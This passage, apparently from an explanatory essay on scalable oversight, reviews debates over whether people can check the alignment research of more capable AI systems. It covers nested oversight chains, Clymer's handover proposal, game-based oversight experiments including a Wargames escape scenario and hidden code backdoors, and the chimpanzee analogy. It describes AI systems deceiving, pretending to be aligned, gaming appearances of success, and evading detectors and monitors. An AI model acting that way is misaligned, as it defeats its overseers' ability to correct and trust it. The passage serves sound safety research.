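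Christiano did not reply in the discussion of these examples, but Shah said neither of them thought an earlier debate about portable air conditioners had much bearing on alignment.

### One property that nobody can check

A participant called Mark accused Wentworth of treating all important properties as hard to check. Wentworth answered that one such property was enough for his argument. If people's survival depends on an AI system having a property they can't check, they can't safely delegate the job of aligning it. His candidates include whether the system is strategically deceptive, whether it will build another AI, and whether its concepts of "human" and "dead" apply to new situations in the way that ours do. If a system needs twenty properties to be safe, people can't be more confident in its safety than they are in the least certain of the twenty.

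Mark replied that strategic deception covers many kinds of behaviour, some of which people can check for. If developers catch a system in simple deceptions, they learn that their training method tends to produce deceptive systems. They can then change the method, study the problem further or stop. People may therefore learn something about the properties they can't check from evidence about those they can.

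Yudkowsky warns that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. After enough of this training, a system that shows no simple deception might be honest, or it might deceive only in ways the detector misses. Another participant mentioned FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange, which looked like an excellent investment until it collapsed. Mark thought that, with current understanding, a developer committed to building a powerful system had a pretty low chance of finding everything dangerous in it. But he saw a decent chance that training wouldn't produce much deception to begin with.

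In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025), Wentworth argued that deliberate deception by early powerful systems is not the main danger. He was more worried that they would produce alignment research that looks right but isn't, and that developers would rely on it to build something stronger. A participant in another discussion of delegating alignment research similarly suggested that innocent mistakes might be the more serious problem because they are harder to see. People can already notice when an AI system puts appearing to succeed ahead of succeeding, because it does this even on fairly easy tasks. A system that tries hard to solve a difficult alignment problem and gets it wrong may give no such warning.

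## The view that checking works across small gaps and can be extended in steps

Many researchers hold a position between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's. They think people can check AI systems slightly more capable than themselves, but not systems far beyond them. In an approach called nested oversight, once people have checked a slightly stronger system and have good reason to trust it, it can help them check a stronger one, which can then help with the next.

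A first-year physics student can't referee a paper on string theory, but she may be able to tell whether a tutor explains first-year physics correctly. The tutor can judge a doctoral student's work, and the doctoral student can follow much of what his supervisor writes. If they all report honestly, the first-year student has some reason to believe their verdict on the paper. But if one step is too large, someone in the chain can't follow the work he has to judge. Small steps also don't help if one of them lies or is careless, because the student has no other way to check the verdict.

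The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that better tools can make up for a very large gap in ability. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he imagines asking a huge team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to evaluate new research in string theory. He doesn't expect them to get far, even if someone splits the job into many parts and AI systems debate the relevant points for them. String theorists might be in the same position if AI systems produced superhuman string theory.

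But Carlsmith doesn't think people have to start with systems so far more capable than they are. His first goal is an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, which Leike called a minimal viable product. Experts already evaluate work of that quality when they read each other's papers, although they can usually trust their colleagues to be honest.

### Research people can test and research they can only argue about

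Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a single number, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Much of the rest is what he calls normal science, which people judge by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof. The remainder is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy. In alignment, this includes work on what agency is, and parts of the overall argument that a system is safe.

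Whether Carlsmith counts research as conceptual depends on the evidence available when people have to judge it. Relativity took enormous conceptual insight, but he doesn't count it because people could check the mathematics and test the predictions. A forecast about the distant future does count, because people have to act before they can see whether it was right.

Carlsmith is most optimistic about experimental alignment research. Researchers can look inside a model and run experiments at computer speed, while neuroscientists have only limited access to the brain. Conceptual research worries him more, because people in fields like philosophy still disagree widely after long debate. He assumes that building a safe superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, will require more conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that major conceptual advances aren't needed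 to build an AI that does expert-level alignment research.

His plan therefore moves in steps from easier-to-check work to harder-to-check work. Developers would automate experimental research first, then use it to test ways of checking conceptual research. For example, they could keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce the results with the system's help. They could apply Leike's test with planted flaws to philosophical arguments. They could train a system only on data up to a certain date and have it predict what happened next.

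Carlsmith also wants evidence about the process that produced the work. A detective may believe a detailed alibi partly because he doubts the suspect could invent so much consistent detail, but the same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little. For AI systems, evidence about the process could come from examining their internals, or from studying whether good behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to harder ones.

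One reader replied that testing can't do as much for conceptual work as Carlsmith hopes, and that even ordinary science depends on such work. In the reader's example, some sources give about 1 millisecond as the time nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling molecules, while others give about 10. Repeating the experiments would confirm both numbers. The reader thinks the shorter time is how long the molecules take to drift out of the gap between cells, which is a different process. Someone who trusted only experiments might never think of this and decide that the answer depends on the method. Carlsmith answered that finding such an explanation takes conceptual thinking, but that people can probably test it once an AI system has proposed it.

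The reader's worry about omissions is harder to answer. He can usually check an AI system's claim that a paper overlooks something important, but not its claim that the paper overlooks nothing. Another participant suggested a lower standard, such as a system that overlooks no more than human researchers do. Carlsmith noted that companies will face similar problems when they automate other sciences, so they have commercial reasons to solve them, and the reader roughly agreed. But this is limited comfort, as Carlsmith's essay also explains. A mistake in ordinary AI development may only ruin a training run, but developers might not get another chance after a mistake in the argument that a dangerous system is safe.

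Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues criticize a similar plan in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). The plan starts with AI agents that write code, run experiments and design evaluations, and developers confirm that the agents are not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even without scheming, the plan could produce convincing but disastrously misleading safety assessments, because alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers would help if their mistakes were unrelated, but if they all tend to make the same mistake, a larger panel only becomes more confident in it. A test with planted flaws would reveal little about such errors, because researchers can only plant flaws they know how to recognize.

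### Clymer's proposal for handing over the work

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, says his goal is to put himself out of a job. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, he argues that human approval will eventually become a formality. AI agents that completed 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day would do about twenty years of full-time human work daily, more than anyone could keep up with. He therefore asks when handing the remaining safety work to an AI system would be safer than continuing to supervise it.

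Clymer sets two conditions. The system must be more capable than the people it replaces at everything the work requires. It must also be more trustworthy, meaning that it is about as safe as it appears in tests and stays that way throughout the work. He expects trustworthiness to be harder to establish than capability.

The system could build and check a somewhat more capable successor, which would then do the same, so it wouldn't have to design a safe superintelligence by itself. Clymer illustrated this with AI imitations of Yudkowsky. People would train a system to do what Yudkowsky could do in three months. That system would create one that does what he could do in six, and the period would keep doubling, reaching 32 years after seven doublings. Clymer thinks ten copies of the three-month system could tell whether a six-month system was as competent as it should be.

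Each system would test its successor on shorter tasks and then trust it with longer ones, including building its own successor. Clymer accepts that the people at the start couldn't control the systems at the end, which would be fully capable of doing something else. He thinks people could still trust them if every system in the chain was trustworthy and made sure its successor was too.

Yudkowsky asked how such a chain could begin when people can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones. Standard training methods can often produce a system that finds solutions if people can recognize a solution when they see one. Otherwise, the system learns to exploit the flaws in their judgement. In his example, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded AI safety work, wanted an AI system in 2020 to say honestly whether its forecast of human-level AI around 2050 was groundless. But whenever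 the foundation held an essay contest for criticism of its views, the judges gave the prize to someone who said the risk was even smaller than the foundation thought. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could train a system on those judgements and get better opinions than the judges had. He said his own institute would have the same problem.

Small steps alone don't answer this objection. If people reward bad arguments when training the first system, it may learn to approve of such arguments too, and then train its successor to do the same. Clymer agrees that training AI systems to repeat people's current opinions about alignment would work badly. He would train them to imitate how people improve their opinions, and check whether they respond to new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people do. People can test this on questions with known answers. Another participant asked why good performance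 on such questions should carry over to alignment. Clymer thinks it basically would, as long as the system isn't seriously misaligned or likely to become so.

Yudkowsky compared the proposal to "IQ 60 people controlling IQ 80 people", who control IQ 100 people, and so on, until the IQ 60 people are really in charge of a government and getting honest reports. Clymer accepted the description if "creating" replaced "controlling" (the exchange also appears in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*). That change makes choosing the first successors even more important, because their creators may be unable to correct them later.

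Yudkowsky also thought that any AI system able to imitate him would already be dangerous. Clymer said such a system might be dangerous by default, and that preventing this is most of the problem people have to solve. If people succeed with the early systems, he hopes those systems will prevent it in later ones. A participant asked what developers should do when they find signs that an early system is only pretending to be aligned, since training against the signs may just remove them. Clymer suggested using a different detection method to check whether the training had worked. The participant replied that developers mostly wouldn't know whether it had, and Clymer agreed that this kind of research would be tricky.

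Another objection was that the work can't always be divided. Ten people with three months each generally can't do what one person does in six, because some steps depend on earlier ones and people lose information when they pass work on. The participant who raised this added that Ought, a research organization, had tried roughly the same thing years earlier and it hadn't worked at all. The objection applies more to producing the work than to checking it, and Clymer doesn't expect developers to use this exact method. He expects AI systems to gain most of their abilities from tasks with automatic checks, followed by some training on tasks that are hard to check. That could make the systems capable enough, but people would still have to judge the work on the hard-to-check tasks.

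### Oversight as a game

Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how well nested oversight would work. They first modelled a single link as a game in which one player, the Guard, does the checking and the other, the Houdini, tries to get past it. Fourteen language models played both roles against one another, apart from a few omissions, and the win rates gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. The difference between the Guard's and the Houdini's ratings gives the Guard's chance of winning, by the same formula as in chess.

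They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then proposed that a model's rating in a role depends on its general ability g as follows:

- if g is below g₁, rating = E₁
- if g is between g₁ and g₂, rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁)
- if g is above g₂, rating = E₁ + α(g₂ − g₁)

Below g₁, the model can't really play the game, so a little more general ability doesn't change its rating. Between g₁ and g₂, each additional point of general ability adds α points to the rating. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows, so the rating stops rising.

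A simple counting game shows both plateaus. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can't lose, because the opponent has to leave the total between 17 and 20. The same reasoning applies to 11, 6 and 1, so the first player can always win by starting with 1. The researchers asked models to write programs that play this game. The weakest models stayed on the lower plateau, better ones improved with general ability, and the improvement stopped once models had found the winning strategy. Some models, especially weaker ones, did not fit the curve well.

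The researchers then used four games that resemble oversight more closely:

- In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to identify a sixth player who is secretly working against them.
- In Debate, the two debaters are the Houdinis and argue for three rounds, and the judge is the Guard. Theorists have proved encouraging results about debate under idealized conditions.
- In Backdoor Code, one model adds a hidden fault to a program, and another has to say whether the program contains one.
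- In Wargames, one model plays an AI system that tries to escape from a fictional company, and another plays its monitor. A third model narrates the events and decides whether the system escaped.

More capable models were generally better Guards, but how much better depended on the game. In Debate, the debaters' ratings stayed flat as capability rose, which the researchers expected because debaters argue against each other. More capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions but hardly any better on the fourth. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were better at adding a fault that worked, but their working faults were no more likely to get past the Guard.

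### How many links a chain should have

Suppose people want to check a system that is Δ points of general ability above the best system they already trust. They could have the trusted system check it directly, or divide the gap into n equal steps. In the second case, the trusted system checks one that is Δ/n points above it, which then becomes the Guard for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiplied the Guards' chances of winning. They did this for each n from 1 to 20 and chose the n that gave the highest product.

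More links mean a smaller gap at each one, but also more places where the chain can fail. The best number depends on how much the game favours the Guard. In the simplest case, each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings. If the Guard's rating is A points higher than the Houdini's when they have equal general ability, then

chance that the chain succeeds = [1 / (1 + 10^((Δ/n − A)/400))]^n

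If A is 0 and the gap is 800 points, a direct check succeeds one time in 101. With two links of 400 points, each link succeeds one time in 11, so both succeed one time in 121. Dividing the gap therefore slightly lowers the chance of success, and dividing it into more links lowers it further.

If A is 800, a direct check is an even match. With two links, each Guard leads by 400 points and wins ten times in eleven, so the chain succeeds about 83% of the time. Five links raise this to about 88%. A sixth link lowers it, because the added chance of failure outweighs the benefit of smaller steps.

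When A is very large, failures are rare, and the chance that some link fails is roughly n × 10^((Δ/n − A)/400). This is smallest when

n = Δ × ln(10) / 400

or about one link for every 174 points. For a gap of 1,500 points the formula gives 8.6, and the best whole number is 9.

A is a rough measure of how much easier checking is than getting past the check. In this simple case, a chain can help only if A is positive, so the middle position requires a version of Christiano's claim to hold at every link. Checking doesn't have to be so easy that people can check the final system directly.

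The slopes differ in the four games, so the Guard's advantage changes with general ability. Engels and colleagues extended straight lines through the measured ratings and estimated how often the best chain would succeed across a gap of 400 points.

| Game | Guard's rating as general ability rises | Houdini's rating as general ability rises | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Stays about the same | 51.7% |
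| Mafia | Rises more steeply than the Houdini's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays about the same | 9.4% |

The much higher success rate for Debate is not directly comparable with the others, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, while a player who acted at random in the other games would almost never win. Success generally becomes less likely as the gap grows, and outside Debate its probability is close to zero at a gap of about 1,000 points.

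In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, the best number of links increases with the gap, because Guards gain more from general ability than Houdinis do. In Backdoor Code, two links are best only for a middle range of gaps. Guards start with an advantage in this game, but Houdinis improve faster and eventually overtake them, after which a single link is best.

### What the games can say about human checkers

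No human played as a Guard, so the games didn't test the first link of a real chain, in which people check an AI system. Nobody knows where a human expert would fall on the fitted lines. Chatbot Arena ratings measure how much people prefer a model's answers, not how well it checks work. People might have done better than the models in Backdoor Code, since Engels and colleagues say the hidden faults were often obvious to humans, but real programs are much longer. Experiments with human judges provide more direct evidence.

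The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points. The estimates for a gap of 400 therefore extend the lines beyond the measured range, although the researchers' own curve predicts that the lines eventually flatten.

The researchers also measured only single links and calculated how a chain would perform. Their calculation assumes that once a Guard has won, the system it checked can serve as the next trusted Guard. But identifying the hostile player in Mafia doesn't make that player honest. Developers would still have to retrain or replace the system and confirm that this had worked. On the other hand, the estimates could be too pessimistic if the systems in a real chain were as well-intentioned as Clymer hopes, since every Houdini was told to get past the Guard. The games are most useful for comparing kinds of oversight, and they don't show how large a capability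 gap people can check across.

### How errors add up along a chain

Suppose a chain has five links, each 95% reliable. If the links fail independently, the chance that all five succeed is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

For the whole chain to be 95% reliable, each link would have to be about 99% reliable. Engels and colleagues point out that risk also accumulates when people use a chain repeatedly and any failure would mean permanent loss of control. If each use had a 77% chance of success, the chance that three uses would all succeed would be only 46%.

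The links are unlikely to fail independently, because the systems would probably learn from similar data by similar methods and so tend to miss the same things. This doesn't necessarily make the whole chain less reliable. A chain of five links, each 95% reliable, succeeds 95% of the time if the links always fail together, but 75% of the time if no two ever do. But shared weaknesses do make a second checker at each link less useful. Two checkers that each miss 5% of faults would both miss only 0.25% of them if they were independent, but 5% if they always missed the same ones.

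A bigger problem may be that the 95% figure could be wrong for later links. People can estimate the first link's reliability using work they know how to mark, but they can't do this for later links if the work is beyond them. A bad system that passed an earlier check may also be a much worse checker than they think. If reliability fell by five percentage points at each link, from 95% to 75%, all five would succeed only about 44% of the time.

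Errors could also shrink along the chain. Clymer compares a system's alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push but falls out after a large one. He suggests that a varied group of AI systems could notice and repair one another's faults before the next step, but he doesn't know whether they would. They would have to recognize the faults, including any that their own training had taught them to overlook.

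## The argument from apes to the size of the gap

A chain of overseers works only if people can oversee the first AI system in it, so it matters how much more capable than people AI systems will be. Nobody has ever met a mind much more capable than a human one, so writers on AI often use the nearest example, the difference between humans and chimpanzees. If AI systems become as far ahead of people as people are of chimpanzees, checking their work sounds hopeless.

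### The scale from mouse to Einstein

Yudkowsky drew the best-known version in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, now on the website Read the Sequences. He begins with a line that shows intelligence as people meet it in everyday life, from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He then replaces it with a longer line that extends far to the right. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near its left end, with the last two almost together.

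Yudkowsky puts the two humans so close together because they have nearly the same brain. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein's advantage may come from a few minor genetic differences. A chimpanzee's brain differs much more from either. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be way off on the right.

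They may have been measuring different things. Yudkowsky's line shows distance in brain design, but two people with almost identical brains can differ so much in what they achieve that one discovers general relativity and the other can't follow a popular book about it. The distance in performance on the task is what matters to a checker, and Yudkowsky's line doesn't show it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted the comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He suggested that the village idiot is probably closer in intelligence to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence. He also thought humans are better seen as the least intelligent animals able to start a technological civilization than as the most intelligent animals possible.

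### Three inferences from one comparison

People use the comparison to support three different claims:

- Minds far more capable than ours are possible.
- A small change in brains can bring a large change in power.
- A lesser mind cannot understand a much greater mind's work.

There are good reasons to believe that much greater minds are possible. *Plenty of room above us*, an introductory essay, attributes the human level of intelligence to accidents such as how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull can pass through the birth canal. Yudkowsky adds that people need all their concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, although their brains contain trillions of synapses. Engineers don't have to work within these limits. But this argument is about what could exist eventually, so a developer can't use it to estimate how far ahead of people the next system will be.

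The claim about power starts from how little humans and chimpanzees differ biologically. In a debate about AI (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have, but less than 10% of humans' impact on the environment. If AI develops in the same way, a small improvement could turn a harmless system into an extremely powerful one, and developers would get little practice with systems in between.

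Power doesn't make work hard to check, though. An army of a million can defeat an army of a thousand with a plan that any corporal could follow. A system could also be far more capable than people and still produce work they can check, as chess programs do.

Only the claim about understanding bears directly on checking. Yudkowsky makes a version of it when he writes that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot. Even this claim doesn't by itself show that checking would fail, because a checker can sometimes judge work without understanding it.

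### What a chimpanzee could check

Suppose a keeper builds a box that drops a peanut when a chimpanzee pulls a lever. The chimpanzee knows nothing about springs, but it can pull the lever and see whether a peanut comes out. If a second box works only half the time, the chimpanzee will probably prefer the first after enough pulls. Someone could use these preferences to train a machine that designs boxes, much as developers use human ratings in RLHF.

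This check works because the result is immediate, the chimpanzee can see it and cares about it, and it can try again without penalty. But the chimpanzee can check only whether a peanut comes out and how it tastes. A machine trained on the chimpanzee's preferences might learn to add sugar, but that training would not teach it to keep out a mould that damages the liver over several years.

Suppose a vet offers a vaccine against an infection that makes 10 in every 100 chimpanzees ill each year, and the vaccine reduces this to 1. The chimpanzees can't tell whether the vaccine works by inspecting it, because they have no idea of germs. No single animal can observe the benefit either. For 91 of the 100, the year goes the same way with or without the vaccine, and the other nine notice only that they are well. To see the benefit, someone has to count how many fall ill in the vaccinated group and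 compare that with an unvaccinated group.

Each chimpanzee does notice the needle. If chimpanzees rated the vet's work, they would score an injection of salt water through a finer needle higher than the vaccine. Training a vet on those ratings would be worse than choosing treatments by tossing a coin, because the ratings would consistently favour the useless injection.

A contract is even harder for a chimpanzee to check than a vaccine. Suppose the owner of a forest signs a promise not to cut it down for fifty years. This may matter more to the chimpanzees who live there than any vaccine, but nothing in the forest changes on the day he signs. The value of the promise depends on what a court would do if he broke it, and perhaps on whether the contract lets him sell the land to someone who isn't bound by it. A chimpanzee can't find this loophole or even suspect that there is one. If the trees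 are cut down in the tenth year, it sees the outcome too late and can't connect it with the loophole.

A checker's understanding limits what it can safely allow, as well as what it can judge. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 book on the ethics of AI, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants. In one story the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies. The ants couldn't have anticipated this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. In another story the humans may take only actions that ants recognize, such as leading an infected ant away from the others. This rules out anteater farms but also antifungal treatment, and a fungus destroys many colonies.

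People who approved only the AI work they could follow would face a similar choice. They would be safer from harmful plans they couldn't recognize, but they would also have to turn down the equivalent of the antifungal.

### A threshold that people may have crossed already

Chimpanzees have no concept of a germ or a written promise, and some critics of the comparison think a difference of this kind can arise only once. The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues this at length in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, where he describes the difference as one of zero to one. Humans have a symbolic language for complex concepts, which chimpanzees lack, and they build on the inventions of their ancestors in a way no other animal does. Before Darwin, nobody understood evolution by natural selection. Biologists now do, and later discoveries can refine their understanding but can't repeat the step from having none.

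Vinding also argues that this leap came long after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn science as people do now, but nobody could teach it to them. If so, much of the difference between a modern human and a chimpanzee comes from what people have learned from each other, and a better brain alone would not reproduce it.

In *Incomprehensible Minds*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) made a related objection to the idea that a superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to ants. He thought this would imply a terrible failure of the sciences of mind, which have developed many concepts for describing different kinds of minds. In a passage that Vinding quotes, Hanson says that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem unable to understand anything abstractly. Since people can understand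 things abstractly, he argues, they can learn a lot about minds more capable than their own. Hal Finney, whom Hanson quoted in the same discussion, noted that even insects predict some human behaviour reasonably well.

Vinding also quotes an extreme example from the writer Ramez Naam: a Matrioshka brain, an imaginary computer built around a star to use all its energy. Naam says he could use mathematics to describe the limits on what it could compute, and the speed of light to predict how long two such computers would have to wait for each other's messages.

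These arguments work well against the claim that people could understand nothing about a much greater mind. They are weaker support for the claim that people could check its work. Someone could know the limits on a Matrioshka brain without knowing whether its answer to a question is correct. Similarly, an economist may know why mechanics are tempted to sell unnecessary repairs and still not know whether her car needs a new gearbox. General knowledge does help with some checks, and people have more powerful general rules than any chimpanzee does. Anyone who accepts the conservation of energy, for example, can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without reading it.

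The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. He draws on the theory of computation, in which one simple kind of machine can run every program that any computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks people have a similar universality for explanations. If he is right, an AI system could be faster than people or remember more, but people could in principle understand any explanation it had, and they could use computers to increase their own speed and memory.

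One sceptic asked at what IQ a person becomes universal. He doubted that everyone would invent quantum physics if given eternal youth and a laptop. If some people are universal and others aren't, the boundary must fall somewhere within the human population. If universality is instead a matter of degree, something could have more of it than the cleverest human. A defender could answer that a checker only needs to understand quantum physics, which is a much lower standard than inventing it.

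Time is a more serious difficulty. A language model with a trillion parameters, all of them in use, does roughly a trillion multiplications to produce one short piece of text, often less than a word. A person could do each multiplication with pencil and paper, but doing them all at one per second, without rest, would take more than 30,000 years. The person would then have the model's output but probably wouldn't know why it was good. Even if people can eventually understand everything, they may need someone to find an explanation much shorter than the calculation.

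People who are able to understand why a treatment fails may still take a long time to work it out. Physicians bled their patients for about two thousand years, even though they had language and abstract thought, could see who lived and who died, and most of them wanted to help.

### Skalse's hypothesis about language

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that humans have an innate ability to use complex language, which all other species lack, but may otherwise be only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, perhaps 1.5 times as intelligent. Language alone would give humans a huge advantage because it lets them exchange complex ideas and accumulate knowledge over generations. If language is a single step, Skalse thinks we might get "AI geniuses, but not AI gods", because AI systems wouldn't necessarily gain as much from another step.

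He labelled this free speculation, and he didn't say what the factor of 1.5 would measure. Part of his evidence is that children who grew up among animals, without human company, were not obviously much better than animals at solving problems. One critic compared such a child to a supercomputer used only to play Pong. Humans can learn physics with teaching, but no amount of teaching would get a chimpanzee that far. The critic also thought that communication is itself part of intelligence, since it takes place in the brain. He asked whether a monkey that could communicate perfectly, but was otherwise unchanged, could learn calculus. If it couldn't, language isn't the whole explanation.

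Others accepted that language matters most but reached the opposite conclusion to Skalse. One reader argued that human language must be a fairly primitive way to transmit knowledge, because humans took over the world soon after they acquired it and evolution has had little time to improve it. Teachers spend years trying to bring a student to the level of an exceptional expert and often fail, whereas an AI system could copy the expert. Merging two minds would be harder than copying one, but probably easier for software than for people. It could also avoid many of the misunderstandings that language causes.

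Speed and numbers might also amount to a difference in kind. One participant in a related discussion imagined 10,000 copies of a genius working in parallel, each at 10,000 times human speed. Each copy would do about 27 years of thinking a day, and together they would do about 270,000 years. But speed and numbers aren't interchangeable. *Superintelligence 5*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one.

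If an AI system is faster than people but each copy thinks roughly as they do, a checker can read any page of its work and understand most of it, though this may not last. A participant in the discussion of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online essay about the comparison, imagined waking for one day a month while everyone else carried on as usual. He thought that after only a few of his own days he would probably be completely overwhelmed by what he had missed. Wentworth similarly gave the example of a medieval lord who watches someone make gunpowder and has no idea what is going on, even though his brain is as good as the other man's.

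Skalse agreed that AI systems would have these advantages, and even that unchecked AI systems would end up with most of the power on Earth. But he thought scalable oversight is more realistic if their advantage comes from copying, speed and knowledge than if it comes from overwhelming intelligence. The reader who had called language primitive replied that a group of AI systems collectively far smarter than any group of humans would be hard to oversee for much the same reasons as a single brilliant one.

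Skalse conceded this for a large group that interacts freely for a long time. But developers can prevent the copies from interacting freely and still get useful work from each one. They can try to align a system of roughly human ability before they let its copies talk to each other, and they can limit the group's computing power. Skalse also thought that people could influence a group through its starting conditions, as institutions influence a country for generations.

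These options wouldn't exist for a single mind whose every thought is beyond human understanding. They have drawbacks, though, because copies that can't share discoveries will make slower progress, and a competitor may let its copies talk to each other. Skalse's answer is most convincing for the first systems above human level, before they have had time to develop a private culture.

### What evolution was selecting for

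In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano objects to the comparison for a different reason. He calls it the best argument that AI will become powerful suddenly, but still a weak one. Groups of humans can easily outcompete groups of chimpanzees, but evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. Evolution acts mostly through advantages to individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that would help the whole group. It also doesn't select for skills that will only become useful many generations later. Humans outdo chimpanzees much less dramatically at the things chimpanzees did evolve to do.

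AI companies, by contrast, try to make every system useful. The AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would therefore be nothing like a real one, and Christiano expects usefulness to grow more steadily. This would help checkers a great deal, because developers could practise on systems slightly more capable than people, and perhaps use them as assistants, before they had to judge anything much stronger.

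Yudkowsky replied that evolution wasn't selecting humans for science either. It selected them for things like chipping flint axes and outwitting each other, and the same brains can build nuclear plants. Since evolution adds only a few genes at a time, he infers that some small changes to a chimpanzee-like mind must improve it in a huge number of areas at once, and that AI researchers could come across such a change too. He thinks Christiano's argument gives a reason why AI might differ from evolution, but no positive reason to expect smooth progress. But he accepted that the training methods of the time followed a path somewhat closer to the one Christiano described.

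Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined the disagreement in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He found it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills, which supports Christiano. But he also described how a gradual improvement can have sudden effects. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, and the skill dies out at the first failure. Then

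expected number of learners up to and including the first failure = 1 / (1 − p)

If each generation copies a tradition with 90% accuracy, the tradition lasts about 10 generations on average. At 95% it lasts about 20, and at 99% about 100. Small improvements in copying can therefore make a tradition last much longer, which gives later generations time to add to it.

Ngo also doubted that AI researchers will always pursue every simple change that would make their systems much more useful. Many researchers dismissed neural networks for years after a critical book appeared in 1969. He very roughly estimated a 30% chance that people will avoid such oversights, but the whole exercise moved him only slightly towards expecting a very sudden rise.

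In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope argues that the sudden rise of humans had a cause specific to evolution. He attributes it to people's ability to pass on what they learn, whereas most of what other animals learn is lost when they die. AI developers already train systems on what earlier generations wrote, so AI may not make sudden progress for the same reason.

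In 2025 Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from the village idiot's apparent level to Einstein's, but he hadn't changed his mind about how much room there is above Einstein. He also noted that this took less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. That is short for a field of science but long compared with the weeks or days some people had expected, and it has given developers some time to practise. The pace may reflect how language models learn. Imitating human writing brings them quickly to something like a human level, and going further takes more effort. A system that learned differently might not slow down at that level.

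### One case, and what else lives in the forest

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* raises the simpler objection that humans and chimpanzees are a single case. If greater intelligence generally brought control over less intelligent species, chimpanzees should dominate the leopards that live near them, but leopards kill chimpanzees fairly often. The author, who admits to not being an expert, knows of no general pattern in which the most intelligent animal controls the area it lives in. Humans lived without farms or cities for most of their history.

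The author concludes that a qualitative divide separates humans from other animals. Another might separate AI systems from people, but the author sees no reason to be, say, 90% confident of it. One reader replied that nobody knows where the next threshold is. Another reader suggested that being able to copy oneself and potentially live forever might be enough to cross it.

This objection is strongest against the claim about power. There are many more cases of people trying to check the work of someone more knowledgeable, such as patients judging doctors and clients judging lawyers. These cases may be a better guide to a modestly superhuman system than chimpanzees are.

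### Chimpanzees or laypeople

If people are in the chimpanzee's position, they probably won't be able to check much of an AI system's work, even when the system is only one step ahead. They could still reward it for results that are quick, visible and easy to repeat, like the peanuts. But they couldn't judge the equivalent of the vaccine or the contract, and wouldn't know which proposals were of that kind. Explanations wouldn't help, because people would lack the ability to understand them as well as the facts.

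Nested oversight might still work if developers could build systems at every level in between. Chimpanzees have no such chain, because every species between them and us is extinct. If a small change in design can carry an AI system across the whole gap at once, developers may not have the intermediate systems either.

People have a better chance of checking AI systems more capable than themselves if their position is more like that of laypeople dealing with experts. A layperson can't design a vaccine, but she can understand that 10 in 100 people fell ill without it and 1 in 100 with it. She may miss a loophole in a contract, but she knows that contracts can have loopholes and can ask a lawyer to look for one. If the matter is important enough, she can study it herself. She will still get some things wrong, especially when results take a long time to appear or all the experts share the same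 mistake, as they did with bloodletting.

By definition, a modestly superhuman system is still comparable to the best human experts, so its position among people should usually be more like an expert's than like a human's among chimpanzees. Conitzer describes a similar possibility, in which an AI system understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could, at best, understand one after a lifetime of study. With a lot of effort and help, people could then still contribute usefully to decisions. He doubts that AI will stop there, partly because humans appeared so recently, and he thinks that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can intuitively understand. But AI systems could still pass through this stage, and the work that people check during it may determine how safe the next systems are.

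Laypeople can also get an independent second opinion from an equally skilled expert, which people checking AI systems may not be able to do. A patient who doubts her surgeon can ask another surgeon who is just as skilled and has never met the first. People who doubt a modestly superhuman system can ask human experts, who are by definition less skilled than it is, or another AI system, which may have learned the same mistakes from the same data.

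## What separates human from ape cognition

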